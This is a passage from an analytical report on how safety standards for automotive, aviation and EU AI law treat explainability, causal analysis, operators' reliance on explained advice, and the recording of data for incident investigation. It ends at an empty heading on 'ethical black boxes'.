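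An algorithm inferred an SCM from these data, and its graph connected only brightness, darkness and noise to deviations in the planned path. It left out the other four disturbances, although they also changed the path. The team had set the algorithm to add an arrow only if a statistical test found a link that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. Raising this limit to 5% added fog to the graph, but blur, rain and the covered sensor were still missing at 10%. These three disturbances had smaller effects and were each absent from at least 92% of the rows, so the test had little power to detect their effects.

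This kind of error is dangerous in a safety analysis because an assessor who saw no arrow from rain to the planned path could conclude that rain was harmless.

The team also tried to infer which disturbance had caused an error, using signals from inside and after the model. The diagnosis was right in 30.4% of cases, while always naming the most common disturbance would have been right in 30.8%.

SHAP did somewhat better at identifying possible causes. The team looked at silent failures, in which the endpoint of the planned path moved by more than a metre but the model's written reasons stayed the same. In 52.9% of the matched cases, SHAP ranked the active disturbance among its top five features. This rate should be compared with chance, which depends on the number of features. With 20 features, a random ranking would succeed a quarter of the time. The team applied SHAP to a separate model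 that predicts the deviation, and that model explained only about 12% of the variation in new clips. The result therefore may not show how well SHAP would explain the driving model.

In one silent failure, the car was slowly approaching a stop signal in an artificially brightened scene, and its path deviated by 32 metres. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, the SCM identified a downstream symptom, and the written reasons did not change. An investigator with all three explanations could still have missed the cause.

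Simply comparing the planned paths for the original and disturbed clips worked much better and showed that all seven disturbances had a measurable effect.

### Does "causal" have to mean interventional?

Priyadershi and colleagues take "causal" in the standards to mean interventional in Pearl's sense. They acknowledge that other readings would produce criteria that favour no particular method.

Safety engineers use "explanation" in an older sense. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) builds on the usual chain from fault to error to failure. In its version, poor training data or an unsuitable architecture causes an insufficiency in the model, certain inputs expose it, and a failure follows if later checks do not catch the wrong output. Engineers can analyse this chain with conventional techniques, such as listing each way a component can fail and tracing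 the consequences.

Burton's evidence comes largely from measurement. If λ is the share of test inputs for which the system breaks its safety guarantee, an estimate of the failure rate, the system passes when

1 − λ > AC

where AC is the minimum acceptable probability of keeping the guarantee. Burton says this figure will usually not be enough by itself and that engineers also need evidence about particular weaknesses. They can often get it from targeted tests, though Burton also mentions formal proofs and analysis of the network's internal features. None of this requires an SCM.

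The text of ISO/PAS 8800 fits Burton's reading at least as well. ISO introduces its "causal model" as a way to understand the sources of insufficiencies and to derive requirements and countermeasures. Another clause covers safety analysis based on test results. Against this, Priyadershi and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 8800 lists causal Bayesian networks and counterfactual analysis among its techniques. But these are listed as options, which does not make the other techniques inadequate.

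The stage with the largest gap, hazard analysis, also presents a problem because ISO/PAS 8800 excludes it from its scope and leaves it to the vehicle-level work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The directed-chain criterion relies heavily on clauses about a different activity, the safety analysis of the AI system. A chain is needed, but part of it belongs to a later stage.

Still, the interventional reading seems right in substance. An engineer who says that glare makes the car mistake signs for vehicles should be able to produce the mistake by adding glare.

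But an intervention can be made without a causal explanation method. Priyadershi and colleagues describe their before-and-after comparison as correlational, but it was an experiment, because they compared the same clips with and without a disturbance and nothing else differed. It therefore answers an interventional question directly. ISO already lists injecting possible triggering conditions as one way to verify a system under ISO 21448.

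The comparison was not one of the six scored methods, but we can estimate its score for hazard identification. It would fully meet the criteria for effect size and control of confounding. It would partly meet the criterion for a directed chain, because it links the condition to the behaviour but leaves out the steps between them. It would also partly meet the criterion for listing triggering conditions, because it covers only those that somebody thought to test. It would therefore score six of the eight points, reducing the gap to (8 − 6) / 8 = 25%, which is below the threshold.

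Explanations are still useful alongside testing. Engineers need to know which conditions to test, and a rough method such as SHAP can suggest some. They also need to know which part of the system to change. If the car brakes for a sign in low sun, testing with and without the sun shows that the sun matters, but not whether to change the camera, the classifier or the braking logic. Explanations are also needed after an accident, when investigators have no clean version of the scene for comparison. An SCM with correct arrows would be valuable for all three purposes, but the experiment suggests that engineers should not expect to get one by running an algorithm on their test data.

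### What experts and engineers report

In *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues review 84 papers on explanation in self-driving cars. They find five uses: models that are interpretable by design, interpretable surrogate models, interpretable monitors, by-products such as heat maps, and interpretable methods of generating test scenarios. They consider explanation essential for safe and trustworthy AI, but warn that explanations based on Shapley values, attention or saliency "are neither consistent nor necessarily correct".

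The review only partly supports Priyadershi and colleagues' account of current practice. They call SHAP the most frequent method in the review, but heat maps and attention scores are far more common in its tables. They also say that structural causal models and causal tracing appear at no stage, though the review describes a method called CEMA, which simulates alternative versions of a traffic scene to find out what caused a car's decision. More than 200 people took part in CEMA's evaluation.

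Generating test scenarios with a readable method is the least common use in the review, with only five works, but it may be the most relevant to ISO 21448. One of these works searches for likely failures and describes them as logical statements about events over time, for example that a pedestrian steps out less than two seconds after a van has passed. Such a statement describes a triggering condition, and the failure has already occurred in the simulation that produced it, so its value in a safety case does not depend on whether anyone can explain the network.

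Fresz and colleagues, who interviewed 15 experts on explainable AI and certification between January and March 2024, were more sceptical about explanation. Many experts had successfully used explanation methods to find errors or biases during development. Some expected the methods to have little influence on certification, while others would accept them as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. Almost all doubted that anyone can truly measure explainability, at least without user studies. The researchers recruited from their own networks, and all the experts came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

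Two of the experts raised a problem with any scheme for approving explanations. Certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence has the form the standard requires, and generally assume its content is correct. But an explanation's content could be wrong even if the manufacturer is honest. The NVIDIA scoring would not solve this problem, because it also judges form. A causal graph without an arrow for rain could score full marks and then satisfy a certifier who checked only that the safety case contained a causal graph.

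Engineers also find it hard to say what they want from an explanation. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) asked eight practitioners at Daimler Truck to think aloud as they wrote and checked explainability requirements for Active Side Guard Assist, a truck safety feature. They then discussed the results with the practitioners as a group. The participants had no shared understanding of what an explanation is, and they tended to give explainability lower priority than performance or safety. They struggled to write testable requirements, and when validating them, they often discussed the wording instead of whether an explanation would help its user.

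These results are preliminary and come from one company, and only one of the participants was a safety engineer. But even if the conclusions about the methods turn out to be wrong, the results suggest that the 19 criteria could help engineers write testable requirements. For example, "The braking decision shall be explainable" is impossible to test, but it could be replaced with "For each false braking event, the analysis shall name a triggering condition and reproduce the event by adding that condition."

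### What independent scoring would settle

Priyadershi and colleagues scored the methods themselves and checked that no single one-step change, such as from "satisfies" to "partly", would change a verdict. This is a mild test, because a rater who read "causal" differently would probably change several scores in the same direction. Two one-step changes would bring incident investigation (from 50% to 25%) or data management (from 50% to 17%) below the threshold, and three would do the same for hazard identification. The team also acknowledges that five criteria are its own interpretations of the clauses: two of the four for hazard identification, one of the four for incident investigation and two of the three for data management.

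The team plans to have two or three outside raters review the five interpreted criteria and score all 114 combinations of method and criterion. The raters will work blind at first and then discuss their differences. The team will measure their agreement with statistics such as kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of scores on which two raters agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. If they agreed on 80% of scores and chance would produce 40%, kappa would be 0.67. A weighted version treats a one-step disagreement as less serious than a two-step one. The team will recalculate the verdicts for each rater and has promised to downgrade any that the raters dispute.

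High agreement would show that other people can apply the scoring without relying on NVIDIA's judgement. Low agreement on the five interpreted criteria would mean that the case for causal methods rests more on the team's reading of the standards than on their text. The panel should also include before-and-after testing as a seventh method. Otherwise, it could confirm that SCMs beat SHAP without showing that anyone needs SCMs.

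Even perfect agreement would not show that a particular causal graph is right. Engineers need experiments with known causes to show that, and the driving clips already provide one.

The committee that writes the standards, rather than raters, can decide what they mean. ISO lists both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 as due for revision. The next editions could state whether engineers have to demonstrate a cause by intervention, and whether a controlled test is enough.

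## Do explanations help operators catch wrong outputs?

The road-vehicle clauses mainly concern evidence for engineers, whereas EASA's objectives for operational explainability concern the people who use a system while it runs. Those objectives are based on the assumption that a good explanation lets users rely on the system when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption on several thousand people, with mostly discouraging results.

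### What EASA asks of the explanation

The objectives, in section C.4.1 of the 2024 concept paper, apply from Level 1B, where a system helps somebody decide, for instance by recommending a diversion airport. At Level 1A, a system only improves what the user perceives. One of EASA's examples of Level 1A is a display that points out other traffic, so the aircraft detector would probably need nothing beyond existing flight-deck design rules. If it also recommended a turn to avoid the aircraft, the developer would have to decide what explanation each output needs (EXP-10) and then meet requirements on four subjects:

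- Content: the explanation must be clear and unambiguous (EXP-11), and the user must be able to judge from it whether the decision or action is appropriate (EXP-12). It might include the system's goal, the context of its training, its reasoning, the features of the situation it considered, any trade-offs and the sources of its data.
- Level of detail: this depends on the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's trust in the system (EXP-13). If the system allows customisation, users should be able to adjust the detail (EXP-14).
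- Timing: the developer decides when the explanation appears (EXP-15), and users can ask for more (EXP-16). If a system is about to lower the landing gear, the crew should know beforehand. In an emergency, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation.
- Validity: the developer must ensure that each explanation is valid (EXP-17).

EXP-18 and EXP-19 add training on what to do when a monitor raises doubts about an output, and timely warnings of unsafe operating conditions.

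EXP-12 contains the assumption that explanations help users catch errors, but EASA's suggested means of compliance does not include a test of it. A developer could put all six kinds of content on the screen without checking whether pilots can recognise a bad recommendation. EASA suggests no means of compliance for EXP-17. In EXP-13, EASA expects users who trust a system to accept less detail, but users who trust it too much may most need a prompt to check its output.

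### Three different measures

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Agreement is how often a person's final decision matches the system's output. Correct rejection is how often the person rejects a wrong output. *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines overreliance to include accepting wrong outputs and leaving a decision to a system when that is inappropriate.

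An explanation can improve overall accuracy while making people worse at rejecting errors. In an invented example, a system gives 100 recommendations, 90 of them right, and an explanation raises people's rate of agreement with the system from 80% to 90%, whether the system is right or wrong.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 72 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
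| Wrong recommendations rejected | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Correct decisions in total | 74 | 82 |

If rejecting a correct recommendation wastes a little fuel and accepting a wrong one risks a collision, the explanation has made the operation more dangerous.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result from a November 2026 experiment. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance, which combines following right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be chance. The confidence interval is compatible with a true rate of roughly 31% to 44% with explanations, so a large improvement is unlikely.

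To separate the measures, researchers can record people's decisions before and after they see the advice. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a drone-security study, does this and measures trust separately. One of its measures is relative self-reliance:

RSR = (correct first decisions kept despite wrong advice) / (all correct first decisions that met wrong advice)

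If RSR falls when researchers add an explanation, the explanation is persuading people to give up correct answers.

### Clinicians and a biased model

In a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a biased model. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned 226 clinicians in 13 US states to see predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Each clinician read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Six of the cases came with predictions, some from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one. PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a US government summary, gives the clinicians' accuracy without AI as 73%. Healthcare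 Dive reports how it changed:

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | about −9 |

The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points, and even that could be chance.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says the heatmaps explicitly showed the biased models using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians still followed the models, and unfaithful heatmaps do not seem to be the reason. They were reading written cases and had only a few to get used to the tool, so longer training might help.

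Other medical studies are less informative about whether explanations help people catch errors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but the increase from adding the heatmap was not significant. These figures combine cases where the model was right and wrong, so they don't show whether the heatmap helped surgeons catch its errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) included only cases where the advice was correct, so participants would have done well by accepting all of it.

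### A readable model and a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

A short formula should be easier to interpret than a heatmap. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's formula and others only its prediction. The model used either two or eight features, and both versions gave almost identical predictions.

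In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. They were also slightly more confident in the model, by 0.25 on a five-point scale, than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature version, but they did not follow it more closely.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued each bathroom at $350,000, so the two extra bathrooms added an implausible $700,000. People who could see how the model valued bathrooms corrected its price less than people who could not. They also made worse estimates for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. A second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, gave similar results.

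The third and fourth experiments suggest that people who saw the formula did worse because they were too busy with the numbers to notice the apartment's unusual combination of rooms. The disadvantage of the clear model disappeared when people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and essentially disappeared when a message warned them about the unusual combination.

The participants were members of the public with little at stake, and pilots may behave differently. But the explanation was completely faithful, because it was the model itself, and it still did not help people catch errors. The same formula did help the researchers, who were experts with time to study the model, work out which apartments it would misprice. This supports EASA's requirement for explanations for engineers and certifiers more than its requirement for explanations for operators.

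### Drivers whose car misses a hazard

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested explanations under time pressure. They put 48 drivers in a simulator of a partly automated car. Each driver met six hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and each time the car failed to respond and gave no warning. The drivers were divided equally among four versions of the windscreen display:

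- no added information
- boxes around the objects that the car had detected
- the path that the car planned to take
- both boxes and path

The displays made the failures visible, because a pedestrian had no box or the planned path ran straight through the hazard.

Drivers who saw the planned path reported 15.5 points more trust than those with no added information, and drivers who saw both types of added information reported 20.8 points more. The average score was 45.7. Drivers gave these ratings just after the car had failed, so higher trust was not a good result.

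The type of display had no significant overall effect on whether drivers took over in time. Wang and colleagues did find an indirect effect through situation awareness, which they measured by asking drivers to rate how well they understood the scene. All three displays were associated with higher awareness, and drivers with higher awareness took over more often. For the planned path, the estimated benefit through awareness was 0.327 in the statistical model's units, but an estimated direct effect of −0.342 cancelled it. The boxes had a more promising estimated total effect of 0.440.

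These estimates are very uncertain. With 12 drivers per display, the experiment had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Drivers also rated their awareness after they knew how the event had ended, so success may have raised their ratings.

### Explained advice for air traffic controllers

*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator study in Toulouse with 11 experienced controllers and 10 trainees. An algorithm proposed how to separate aircraft on conflicting routes. In one condition, the screen showed only the proposed routes and instructions. In the other, it also showed a heatmap, with green where each aircraft could safely go and red where it would come within seven nautical miles of another.

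With the heatmap, the participants were more willing to use the tool, and brain recordings indicated a lower mental workload. Both effects were statistically significant but small. The heatmap accounted for about 7% of the variation in willingness and 2% of the variation in workload. It did not significantly change how much the participants thought the tool would improve their work. In interviews, the experts preferred the version without the heatmap, and some worried that the heatmap would clutter the display and hide critical information.

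The study did not measure safety. Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they did not record how quickly or accurately participants resolved conflicts, or how many errors they made, but suggest that such displays could reduce errors. The lower workload does not establish this, because participants may have understood the advice more easily or may have checked it less.

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary findings from Project Bluebird, a British research programme. Controllers thought aloud as they watched two automated agents direct simulated traffic. The display marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to a decision. This helped the controllers notice that one agent was treating a faster aircraft as a concern when it was gaining on another by only 12 knots, a difference they dismissed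 as "basically nothing". The example shows that an explanation can expose poor reasoning to an expert. But the study did not count how many mistakes the controllers noticed, or include a comparison group without the display.

Neither study tested a learned model. The Toulouse system searched through possible routes, and the Bluebird agents used rules and optimisation. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained a neural network to steer one aircraft around a no-fly zone, but no controllers took part.

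Mehmeti and colleagues' explanation also shows why EXP-17 needs a test. At each step, the network estimates the future reward, Q, for turning left, turning right or flying straight on, and selects the action with the highest value. The explanation measures how sensitive that highest value is to each input. A controller who asks "Why left and not right?" needs to know what affects the difference, Q(left) − Q(right). An input that raised all three values equally would look important in the chart but would not affect the choice.

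### Why the results differ

Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and a controller takes ten seconds to read each explanation. The controller would spend almost three hours reading, on average, for each wrong recommendation. Most people would stop reading carefully long before then, and in heavy traffic they would be right to watch the aircraft instead. A trainee reviewing a finished exercise isn't under this time pressure, which may be why the participants in Toulouse thought the heatmap was more useful for training and planning than for live traffic.

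Whether an explanation helps depends partly on whether the person can verify the answer. A driver can see a pedestrian, so a missing box immediately shows that the car has not detected them. A clinician looking at an ambiguous X-ray has no equally quick way to check whether the patient has pneumonia. The map may show that the model used the wrong part of the image, but the model's answer could still be right. The clinician then has to discard the advice and make a difficult diagnosis alone.

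Explanations are therefore likely to work better when they help a person check the answer than when they only describe the model. The green and red zones in Toulouse help with checking because they show what would happen if an aircraft turned. However, the same algorithm produced both the zones and the advice. If it had the wrong wind speed, both could be wrong in the same way, and the heatmap would make the mistake more convincing.

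Air traffic controllers already have ways of checking a tool without an explanation of each output. According to *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026), they learn in which unusual situations a tool is unreliable, compare it with other tools, and are trained never to rely on tools alone. An independent calculation of the distance between aircraft may help them catch a wrong output better than an explanation of why the system recommended a turn.

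Operators may catch more wrong outputs if they think about the case themselves first. In the apartment experiments, people did better when they had made their own estimate or received a warning. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of high-stakes decisions, questions posed by the AI also significantly improved people's ability to follow right suggestions and reject wrong ones, but visual explanations did not. Answering questions takes time, so this approach would suit choosing a diversion airport better than responding to a collision warning.

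A system could also withhold doubtful advice instead of explaining it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. For conditions on which the model was usually wrong, the clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw the model's predictions and 55% when the system withheld them with a notice that it was deferring to the clinician. Withholding therefore recovered less than half the loss, and it left more patients without treatment they needed. The test also favoured withholding, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, whereas a real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong.

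### A trial that could settle the requirement

To justify EXP-12, researchers would have to show that explanations make operators reject more hazardous advice without rejecting much more good advice. They could randomly assign licensed controllers to three groups. One would get conflict advice alone, another would get the advice with explanations, and the third would get the advice with a simpler aid, such as a warning that the traffic pattern is unusual. All the groups would handle the same busy traffic and get the same occasional wrong advice. The main measure would be the share of wrong recommendations that controllers rejected in time to keep the aircraft safely apart, with trust and workload as secondary measures.

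Suppose controllers reject 40% of wrong recommendations without explanations, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. Each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385

independent decisions. If each controller receives eight wrong recommendations, those decisions are not fully independent. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between one controller's decisions, the trial needs 1.7 times as many, or about 82 controllers in each group.

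That is far more than the 21 people in Toulouse, and controllers are hard to recruit. But *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) tested 204 students on a simulated air traffic task and logged their interventions. Researchers could use students to rule out weak designs before asking controllers to test the best one.

Eight errors in a few hours would also keep controllers unusually alert. The researchers should therefore give controllers a long run of good advice before the first error, and analyse the responses to that error separately. This result would be closer to real operations but less precise, because each controller can be surprised only once.

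A larger trial would be needed to justify removing the requirement. With 385 independent decisions per group, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the trial could find no difference even if there were a worthwhile benefit. Ruling out a five-point gain would require about 740 independent decisions, or roughly 157 controllers, in each group, even if the observed difference were zero.

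A clear failure in the trial would be evidence against EXP-12, but only for the type of explanation and task tested. It would not be evidence against the warnings in EXP-19 or explanations that help a crew coordinate with a system. If explanations worked but the simpler aid worked equally well, EASA could require proof that operators catch errors and let developers choose how to help them do so. EASA could already ask developers to run a small version of this trial with their own display, because EXP-12 requires that users be able to judge whether a decision is appropriate.

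## What must be recorded to explain an incident?

Researchers can log every decision a controller makes in a simulator trial, but investigators of a real incident have only what the system recorded. If the aircraft detector gave no warning of an approaching glider, for example, investigators would want to know whether the camera had a clear view of it, what the network detected in the image, what the display showed and what the pilot did. Answering these questions takes several kinds of record, and the largest is thousands of times the size of the smallest.

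### EASA's objectives for recording

Under EXP-09, the developer provides the means to record the operational data that people need afterwards to explain how the system behaved and how it interacted with its user, and the means to retrieve those data. EXP-08 adds the results of the monitors that check inputs, outputs and confidence. EASA expects the recordings to serve three uses:

- **The operator's safety monitoring.** An airline checks how its crews use the system and whether its safety measures work. It could collect the data through a flight data monitoring programme, which some large aeroplanes already need.
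- **The developer's continuous assessment.** The company that obtained the approval looks for deviations from expected behaviour in everyday use. For example, it might find that the inputs have drifted away from the ODD.
- **Accident investigation.** Official investigators reconstruct the events that led to an accident or serious incident. Their purpose is to prevent another one, not to assign blame.

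One recorder can serve all three. The AI system doesn't have to record the data itself, and EASA often prefers that it send the data to a dedicated recorder. This is sensible because a fault in the system could otherwise damage the evidence of that fault.

Recording should start automatically, no later than the system does, and continue for as long as the system operates. A recorder that starts only when a monitor raises an alarm would not be enough. EASA does not say how long to keep the data, so a recorder could presumably overwrite its oldest data.

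For the two monitoring uses, the data should show the nature, time and severity of each deviation. Analysts should be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs during the deviation and, as far as possible, before it. They should also be able to follow trends over longer periods. For accidents, investigators should be able to reconstruct the inputs and outputs accurately and find out when communication or cooperation between the system and its user broke down. EASA notes that this may require voice recordings or images of the user's workstation.

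People entitled to the data should get timely and complete access, along with the tools to convert the data into a readable form. Only the accident record of an airborne system has to survive a crash. It needs a crashworthy memory that holds data for long periods without power, and a means of finding that memory in the wreckage. A ground-based system for air traffic controllers needs durable storage, but the storage does not have to be crashworthy.

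EXP-08 doesn't say whether the monitors' results belong in the accident record. It lists them as data for routine monitoring, which needs no crash protection, so a developer who followed the wording literally could lose the monitors' last warnings in a crash. EASA also doesn't define "inputs". For the detector, the word could mean every pixel of every frame or a short summary of each frame, and the choice largely determines the recorder's cost.

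### Video or detections?

Suppose the detector's camera produces colour images of 1920 by 1080 pixels, 20 times a second, with three bytes per pixel. Raw video then takes up

1920 × 1080 × 3 × 20 × 3,600 ≈ 448 GB an hour

The network's output is far smaller. If it reports 50 detections per frame, each with four coordinates, a class and a confidence score, and each value takes four bytes, the total is

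50 × 6 × 4 × 20 × 3,600 ≈ 86 MB an hour

Flight data recorders on large aeroplanes keep at least the last 25 hours of data. Recording 25 hours would take 2.2 GB for detections or 11.2 TB for raw video. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year would produce about 260 GB of detections or 1,300 TB of video. An airline could easily keep the detections for trend analysis.

There are also options in between. Ordinary video compression at 8 megabits a second would reduce the video to 3.6 GB an hour. Many networks shrink each image before processing it. If this one shrinks images to 640 by 360 pixels, the developer could record the smaller images exactly as the network receives them, at a ninth of the raw size.

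| Record | Size per hour | Failures it could explain | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detections | 86 MB | A late or flickering box, a wrong label, a warning that the display failed to show | Why an aircraft never got a box |
| Detections and compressed video | 3.7 GB | A miss due to cloud, glare or dirt that a person can see | Errors that depend on exact pixel values |
| The network's shrunken input | 50 GB | Nearly any error by the network, if engineers replay it | Whether shrinking the image erased the aircraft |
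| Raw video | 448 GB | The same errors, and those due to shrinking | Faults in the camera itself |

A log of detections gives the least information about missed detections, which are the most dangerous errors. If the detector misses the glider, the log has no entry for it, just as if the glider had been behind a cloud. Developers can improve the log with little effort by including candidates that scored too low for the display. An entry with 40% confidence would show that the network had picked out the glider as a candidate but that the threshold had kept it off the pilot's display.

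The recorder could instead keep raw video for a short time and save it only after a trigger. Ten minutes takes up 75 GB. The detector can't be the only trigger, because it produces no output for an aircraft it misses. The recorder could also save the video after a sharp manoeuvre, an alert from a separate collision-warning system or a button press by the pilot. None of these triggers would catch a miss that nobody noticed, so the recorder could also save one raw frame every ten seconds, or 2.2 GB an hour. Over 3,000 hours, this would give the developer about a million frames in which to look for aircraft that the detector missed.

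### What replaying the model adds

With the exact input and model, engineers can rerun the network to see what it did. They can also edit the image and run it again. Suppose the glider scored 40%, below the detection threshold of 50%, and its score rises to 80% when they remove the haze behind it. This shows that haze contributed to the miss, which no log of detections could show. Engineers can also apply any interpretability method after the event, so the aircraft doesn't need to calculate or store heat maps in flight.

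An exact replay needs the weights, the code that prepares the images, the threshold settings, any random numbers and whatever data the system kept from earlier frames. Different hardware can round numbers differently and move a borderline score across the threshold. Compression is a bigger problem because it changes the pixels. Engineers can check the replay against the log of detections. If the replay does not reproduce the logged boxes, either something is missing or the recording is wrong. The replay should pass this check before engineers draw conclusions from edited images.

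A replay of recorded images also can't show what would have happened if the detector had warned the pilot, because the aircraft would have turned and the camera would have recorded different images. Engineers need a simulation for that, and its results depend on its assumptions.

### The AI Act and the logging standards

The AI Act specifies even less than EASA does about what to record. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three tasks: finding situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, monitoring it after release, and monitoring its operation by the organisation that uses it. The Act lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, and not for systems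 that could cause a physical accident. These fields are the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result.

Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change these periods. Technical documentation must remain available for ten years after the system goes on the market.

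Six months is probably enough after a crash, because investigators secure the evidence within days. That is too short for harm that takes longer to appear. If a system misses a tumour on a scan, the patient may not find out for two years. By then, the hospital could still have the system's documentation but not the log of what the system reported. The phrase about the system's purpose arguably requires a longer period here, but a hospital would have to work that out for itself.

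Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarises the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI logging. Under the draft, a system makes log entries during routine operation, when an automatic check runs and when a person intervenes. Entries include error codes, error severity, the failed operation, retries, any fallback and the recovery steps. They also include times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. The draft prescribes no fixed format, and it reserves long-term storage for logs that a law or regulation requires.

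These fields suit a conventional program, which usually reports an error when it fails. A learned model can fail without reporting one. When the detector misses the glider, every operation succeeds, so there is no error code to log. A developer could satisfy the list of error fields and still have nothing useful for an investigator. The standard is meant for use with a risk management system, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. A careful developer would therefore identify silent misses as a risk and also log the inputs and outputs needed to study them.

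A European companion, EN 18229-1, covers which events to log under the Act and refers to the international standard for help with the design. It distinguishes changes inside the system, such as a new pattern of sensor values, from changes in its users or surroundings. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the international standard was still a final draft and the European one was still out for comment. The delay to the high-risk rules gives the committees more time to finish. Finished standards matter to companies because, once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the Act (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

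These articles mostly do not apply to cars and aircraft, because the Act covers them through their own safety laws. The six-month minimum could therefore apply to a learned system that controls traffic signals but not to a self-driving car.

### What vehicle recorders keep

An event data recorder stores what a car did just before, during and after a crash. In the EU, *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (EUR-Lex, 2019), in the version consolidated in August 2026, requires it to record speed, braking, the car's position and tilt, the state of all its safety systems, and relevant inputs to its accident-avoidance systems. Drivers can't switch the recorder off. The data must be anonymous but must identify the vehicle's type, variant, version and fitted safety systems. These details may not identify the learned model, because a manufacturer can replace a model through a software update without changing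 the car's type.

The US rules on crash recorders are about to become more demanding. Under a 2006 rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), recorders in light vehicles built since September 2012 must record the five seconds before a crash, at two samples a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised this to 20 seconds and ten samples a second. NHTSA's research had found that five seconds was often too short to include the critical manoeuvre in crashes at intersections or where a car left the road.

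NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) postponed the September 2027 deadline for carmakers to comply. A quarter of a manufacturer's new cars must meet the requirement from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031, with later dates for small manufacturers. The rule applies only to cars that have a recorder, but over 99% do, according to the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety.

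Neither recorder was designed to show why an automated system acted. The United Nations has a separate requirement for automated cars, called data storage for automated driving. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the car to record each time the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or has a serious failure. Each entry has a time and, where relevant, a reason. These entries can establish whether the person or the system was driving, but they don't include what the system detected around the car.

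| Rule | Main contents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| EASA, EXP-08 and EXP-09 | Inputs, outputs, deviations, monitors' results and interaction with the user | None stated |
| AI Act | Events relevant to risk and monitoring; exact fields only for remote biometric identification | At least six months for logs |
| Draft ISO/IEC 24970 | Errors and how the system handled them, times, components | Left to other laws |
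| EU event data recorder | Speed, braking, position, tilt and safety systems | Shortly before, during and after a collision |
| US event data recorder | Vehicle motion and controls, such as speed, braking and throttle | Five seconds before a crash, rising to 20 between 2028 and 2031 |
| UN Regulation 157 | Changes of control, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres and failures | Left to national law; a footnote recommends room for 2,500 entries, about six months' use |

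### The case for an "ethical black box"

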